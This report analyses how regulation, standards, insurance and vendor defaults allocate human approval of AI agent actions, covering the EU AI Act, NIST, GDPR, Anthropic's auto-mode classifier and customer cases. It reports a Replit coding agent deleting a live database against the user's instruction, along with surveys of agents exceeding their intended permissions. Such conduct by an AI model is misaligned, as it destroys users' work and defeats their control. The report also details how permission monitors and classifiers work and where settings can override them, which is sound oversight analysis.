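None of these oversight duties applies yet, so there is no experience of enforcement to learn from. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk obligations. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Pinsent Masons' *Rules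 on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, published before the change became law, includes human oversight among the delayed duties.

Article 14 doesn't mention agents, and the Act is hard to apply to them. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its intended purpose, but a general office agent can do whatever its user asks. An employer who tells such an agent to rank job applicants may turn it into a high-risk system. By changing the purpose, the employer may also take on a provider's legal duties, including designing the oversight, without having built anything. Most people who type that request won't know this. A coding agent that cleans up old branches will normally fall outside the high-risk rules, even if it deletes a lot of work.

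### US standards for agents

In the United States, the main federal work on agents is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards but doesn't license products. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. Another part of NIST published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control their permissions.

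The concept paper covers questions that matter for allocation, such as how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. It also covers how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who authorises its actions, so that a record shows who approved what. Good answers would make permission tiers easier to enforce and audit. But a standard for recording approval doesn't determine which actions need it, so a company could comply fully and still let its agent delete anything without approval.

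Voluntary standards can still become hard to avoid if customers write them into contracts. They could also supply the detail that laws leave out, as European standards bodies are meant to do for the AI Act. For now, NIST's work is closer to Singapore's voluntary framework than to the NRC's licensing.

### Laws that do assign decisions

A few laws require a person to make a particular decision, or require a company to state who will make it. Most predate the current interest in agents or have little to do with it.

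| Rule | What it assigns | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A company generally can't leave a decision with legal or similarly serious effects entirely to a machine, with exceptions such as explicit consent | Since 2018 |
| California's SB 1120 | Only a licensed health professional may decide that an insured patient's treatment isn't medically necessary | Since 2025 |
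| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Two people must confirm a remote biometric identification, with exceptions | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| Part 53 | The applicant must allocate every safety function, and operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately | Since April 2026, for applicants who choose it |

The first three work like permission tiers. Each names a decision and restricts what a machine may do with it, without grading the machine as a whole. Legislators can write such rules when they can describe the decision in advance and already want a person to be accountable for it, but they can't list everything someone might ask a general-purpose agent to do.

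The GDPR also shows how a law can deal with people who approve everything. European data protection authorities have advised that a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human signature, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further, ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. So a bank can't necessarily comply by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

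This reasoning could apply to agents whose users accept nearly every request. But a court usually sees such a case only after someone complains, and a customer who receives a refusal can rarely tell how long an employee spent on the decision.

### What made regulation work, and whether AI rules have it

The nuclear and driving cases suggest that regulation produces real allocation decisions when four conditions hold. First, the duty covers identifiable functions, so a company can't satisfy it with a general promise of oversight. Second, someone outside the company examines the allocation. Third, that person can withhold something the company wants, such as a licence or permission to run a smaller crew. Fourth, tests or operating records show whether people can do the work they have been given.

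Two industries are too few to prove that all four are necessary. NuScale's review had all of them, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The Autopilot recall suggests that evidence and power can achieve something even when the product's official level doesn't help. Military procurement suggests that a duty without evidence and power achieves little.

| Condition | NRC licensing under Part 53 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | NIST and Singapore |
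|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable functions | Yes, for safety functions | Rarely; mostly general oversight | Singapore suggests types of action; NIST concentrates on security and identity |
| Outside reviewer before use | Yes | Usually not | Not required |
| Power to refuse | Yes, by withholding a licence | Mainly after sale, by restricting or withdrawing the system | None |
| Evidence from tests or operation | Human factors analysis and a programme to learn from operation | Logs, monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Recommended at most |

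The AI Act's biggest weakness is that providers of most high-risk systems, including those for hiring and lending, assess their own compliance. They must write technical documentation that covers human oversight, and authorities can demand to see it, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the system goes on sale. NuScale had good reason to fill in its database properly because it could expect the NRC to read it. A provider that doubts anyone will ask for its documentation has less reason to put real decisions in it. Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover may partly make up for this if authorities investigate often enough for companies to take the risk seriously.

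Requiring a licence for every high-risk system would be a poor solution. The NRC spends years reviewing a design that will change slowly, while a company may replace the model behind its agent several times a year. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned for the change in its original assessment. In most cases, the provider would again do the assessment itself.

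The Act's requirements for evidence are stronger. High-risk systems must generate logs automatically, and both providers and users must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also monitor their systems in use and report serious incidents. An authority could use the logs to compare the oversight described in the file with what people did. For the bank's loan agent, it could check how often employees changed a recommendation and how quickly they approved the rest, if the bank had recorded this.

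Low rejection rates would still be ambiguous, but the authority could resolve this by having the bank use the method of Anthropic's experiment and plant a few clearly wrong refusals in its employees' queue, with safeguards so that no real customer is affected. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test, but it does require that people can oversee the system effectively. A bank whose employees approve most of the planted errors would struggle to argue that it meets this requirement.

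## Whether organisations gain by keeping to a scheme

Most companies that use agents will never have a regulator read their allocation decisions. They will keep to a scheme only if it saves money, wins customers or prevents losses they would bear themselves. So far the drawbacks of approval are much easier to see than the benefits.

### What approval takes from users

A programmer can answer a permission prompt in seconds, but the agent may wait much longer for that answer. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three finished code submissions in the morning. One unanswered prompt at 10:05 could have left the agent idle all night.

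Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from prompts. It also reports that, among business customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use the mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes for colleagues to review).

That figure probably overstates the effect of removing the prompts. These people chose auto mode, and programmers who already give agents a lot of work have the most reason to choose it. Pull requests also vary in size and usefulness. Anthropic could get a better estimate from its own rollout, because it changed the default for Team plans in August and for Enterprise plans about six weeks later. Comparing the two groups during those six weeks would include people who hadn't chosen auto mode.

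### How the default changed

When Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, users had to switch it on. By the end of September, it was the starting mode for nearly everyone who hadn't chosen another. Anthropic's announcement and Anthropic's changelog give the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 August | New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| 25 and 28 September | Interactive terminal and code-editor sessions follow on every plan and cloud provider |
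| 29 September | Some unattended runs start in auto mode too |
| 16 October | Anthropic returns those unattended runs to manual mode |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team will switch the following week |

The August change took effect on schedule, Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that day. It automatically moved people who had never set a mode. Those who had set a different one kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, organisations with its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode.

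Vonk (2026, *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*) chose auto mode in June but saw the August change of default differently, because a default also applies to users who never thought about it. For those users, the vendor decides who reviews risky actions. Anthropic's old default gave that job to the user, and the new one gives it to a model. Anthropic also sells the agent's work, so it benefits when agents run for longer, even if its safety reasons for the change are sound.

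Suppose a company's written policy in July said that a programmer approves every risky shell command, and the company relied on the default setting to enforce this. By October, new sessions would no longer follow the policy because a software update had changed the default, although nobody at the company had changed anything.

Administrators can prevent this with managed settings, which apply to a whole organisation. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, they can disable auto mode or the mode that skips prompts, and individual users can't override these settings. They can also set the starting mode, but that alone doesn't stop users from switching during a session.

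An administrator can write deny and ask rules for a whole organisation, and can also describe forbidden actions to the classifier in ordinary English. But Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a developer's personal "allow" entry can override some of these descriptions. An ask rule is therefore a more dependable way to require human approval, for example before every push to a shared repository.

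### Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three companies came to use auto mode. Two of them are Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, and Garner Health, a healthcare technology company.

| Company | What it used before | Why staff disliked or avoided it | What replaced it | What some staff still check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
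| Nuro | Approval prompts, and a prototype that sent sensitive actions to a person | Engineers hated watching for prompts | Auto mode, with deny rules for the most dangerous commands | Code reviews that the agent writes on an engineer's behalf |
| Gusto | Approval prompts | Repeated requests slowed work and pushed engineers towards skipping all checks | Auto mode, with separate controls on outside tools | Work on live infrastructure |
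| Garner Health | Lists of approved commands that staff maintained by hand | The lists were tedious, and combined commands kept failing | Auto mode as the default for all 550 employees | Messages to other people |

Anthropic chose these customers and published their stories on the day it announced the new default, so a company that had tried auto mode and gone back to prompts was unlikely to appear. The accounts still show which parts of a scheme people drop. Staff at all three companies stopped approving routine actions, but some kept a checkpoint where they thought a mistake would be serious.

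Nuro's prototype is particularly good evidence that developers will bother with allocation. Before auto mode existed, an engineer there built a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Nobody required this. The engineer did it because prompts were annoying and the company's security and legal concerns ruled out skipping them altogether.

The remaining checkpoints are less secure than they appear in the table. One Gusto engineer switches modes by hand before working on live systems, so that checkpoint depends on the engineer remembering to switch. Garner's restriction on messages is one manager's own configuration. An organisation-wide ask rule would protect against forgetting in both cases.

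Gusto found that auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May, and Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The classifier may be useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. To tell whether the classifier is helping, Gusto would need to count how many refusals stopped something harmful.

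### How other organisations set permissions

Surveys by other companies suggest that organisations favour human approval but often don't work out the details. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a survey by the software review site G2, 77% of respondents said they required human approval for sensitive work, while 42% let agents run core workflows unsupervised. Deloitte found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on which decisions need approval. The two surveys' findings are compatible, because a company can require approval for sensitive work without deciding what counts as sensitive.

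Agents often have more access than the policy implies. *Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey in which most respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherited access meant for a person or another system. AlgeriaTech News reports an analysis by Opsin Labs in which 60% of the agents that companies had configured beyond default settings could access everything.

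The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents often exceed their intended permissions. According to Claw Times, 53% of the 445 security and IT professionals surveyed said this had happened at their organisation, and only 8% said it never did. Zenity, which commissioned the survey, sells governance software for agents and gains if companies worry about this. The survey also doesn't show that following a scheme saves money, which would require comparing losses at similar companies with and without enforced limits.

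### Insurance

Insurers could reward a good scheme by charging less for cover or by refusing to insure companies without one, but at present many are excluding AI from their policies instead. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that these exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence for pricing AI risk, who warns that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it.

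Under a blanket exclusion, an insurer refuses to cover a loss whether or not the company used checkpoints, so a careful company gets no better cover than a careless one. But the company then bears the whole loss, so it has more reason to prevent one if it knows about the exclusion. Hinton's article suggests that most companies don't know. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh has also warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

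New insurance products are filling some of the gap. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes cover for small and medium-sized businesses that face such exclusions. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) profiles Harbor, a startup that wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer with that access could see whether a company follows its own rules, which it can't learn from a questionnaire.

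The clearest link so far between insurance and an allocation scheme is AIUC-1, an audit standard for agents. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced an insurance policy that depended on AIUC-1 certification (*ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*). According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the standard includes formal approval processes with defined owners. A vendor without such a process would therefore have trouble getting this kind of cover.

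But approval is only a small part of that audit. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, counts more than 50 safeguards in it. Certification may reward a vendor for having an approval process whether or not the vendor chooses the right actions to approve.

The company behind AIUC-1 also has mixed incentives. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to provide certification, audits and insurance together. It earns more if more vendors pass, but loses money if certified agents cause expensive accidents. Its incentive to prevent accidents will be stronger if the company keeps a large share of the insured risk.

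### Liability, buyers and auditors

A documented scheme could also help a company sued for negligence after an accident. The company usually has to answer the charge that it didn't take reasonable care, and records of a sensible checkpoint would support its defence. But records could also hurt a company by showing that it ignored its own written rule. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague policies, unless software enforces the precise ones.

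An early chatbot case shows how a court might approach this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal based its decision on the accuracy of the answer, not on whether an employee should have approved it.

At least one well-known accident did involve a scheme that nobody had enforced. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to make no changes. The customer's instruction was an allocation, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation between test and live databases, which suggests that bad publicity can persuade a vendor to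 build a limit without the involvement of an insurer or court.

Insurance disputes may soon provide better evidence. In July, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) warned that disputes over agents might already be forming. In December, *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) still described fights over AI exclusions as yet to come. A ruling that a company lost its cover because it had switched off a promised checkpoint would give other companies a strong reason to keep theirs on.

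Buyers have influence earlier, because they can refuse to sign a contract. G2 advises vendors to build approval steps, detailed permissions and audit trails, and to advertise them in their security documents. Some vendors already promote their certificates. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026) records that the maker of the coding tool Cursor added AIUC-1 to its security page in August and offers its certificates and reports on request. According to Resilient Cyber, JP Morgan belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, so at least one large bank is helping to set the standard.

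An organisation that buys a certified agent still has to decide how to use it. A bank, for example, must decide whether a certified coding tool may change a live payment system, and the bank's settings may allow more than the auditor tested. The bank would need its own records to prove that it made and enforced that decision. Claude Code can supply some of these records. Since 15 October, the data it exports has identified whether a permission rule or the classifier allowed or blocked an action.

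### A small software team and a bank

Suppose that five programmers each work 220 days a year, at a cost of $100 an hour, and that if they approve every action, each answers 50 prompts a day and spends 10 seconds on each prompt. Suppose also that the agent attempts one harmful action a year, which would cost $20,000 if nothing stopped it.

The table below uses a catch rate of 13.6% for people, from Anthropic's experiment with testers, and 83% for auto mode, from Anthropic's March test on real overreach. The last row adds one detailed prompt per person per week, which takes 33 seconds to answer and catches half of what auto mode misses.

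| Arrangement | Cost of people's time per year | Loss prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| People approve every action | $15,300 | $2,700 |
| Auto mode alone | Almost nothing | $16,600 |
| Auto mode and one detailed weekly prompt per person | $200 | $18,300 |

Having people approve every action would cost this team more than it saved. Even if they caught 60% of harmful actions, about the best rate in the studies of ordinary prompts, approval would cost $15,300 and prevent $12,000 of loss. At the testers' rate, approval would pay for itself only if the harmful action cost more than about $112,000.

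Under these assumptions, the weekly prompts are worth having only because they are rare. If people caught only 5% of what auto mode misses, as the testers did, the prompts would prevent about $180 of loss and roughly break even. The team would do better to start with deny rules and backups, which take almost no daily effort. Its settings file already records the rules, so the team has little reason to write a separate policy document unless a customer or insurer asks for one.

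A bank has more to lose from a single action. Suppose its agents propose 1,000 payments a day for 250 days a year, and one in 10,000 is wrong and unrecoverable. Reviewing each payment for 33 seconds at $60 an hour would cost about $137,500 a year. If the average wrong payment is $50,000, review prevents about $170,000 of loss a year even at the testers' poor catch rate. If the average is $5,000, review costs more than it saves even when it catches half the errors.

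The bank therefore gains from a checkpoint on payments above a certain size but loses money by applying it to smaller ones. It also has more reason than the software team to document its choice. According to Claw Times, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, recommends human checkpoints before agents carry out transactions, along with narrow permissions and complete audit trails. If the bank has a brokerage business, it should expect questions about where it set the threshold and whether its software enforces that threshold.
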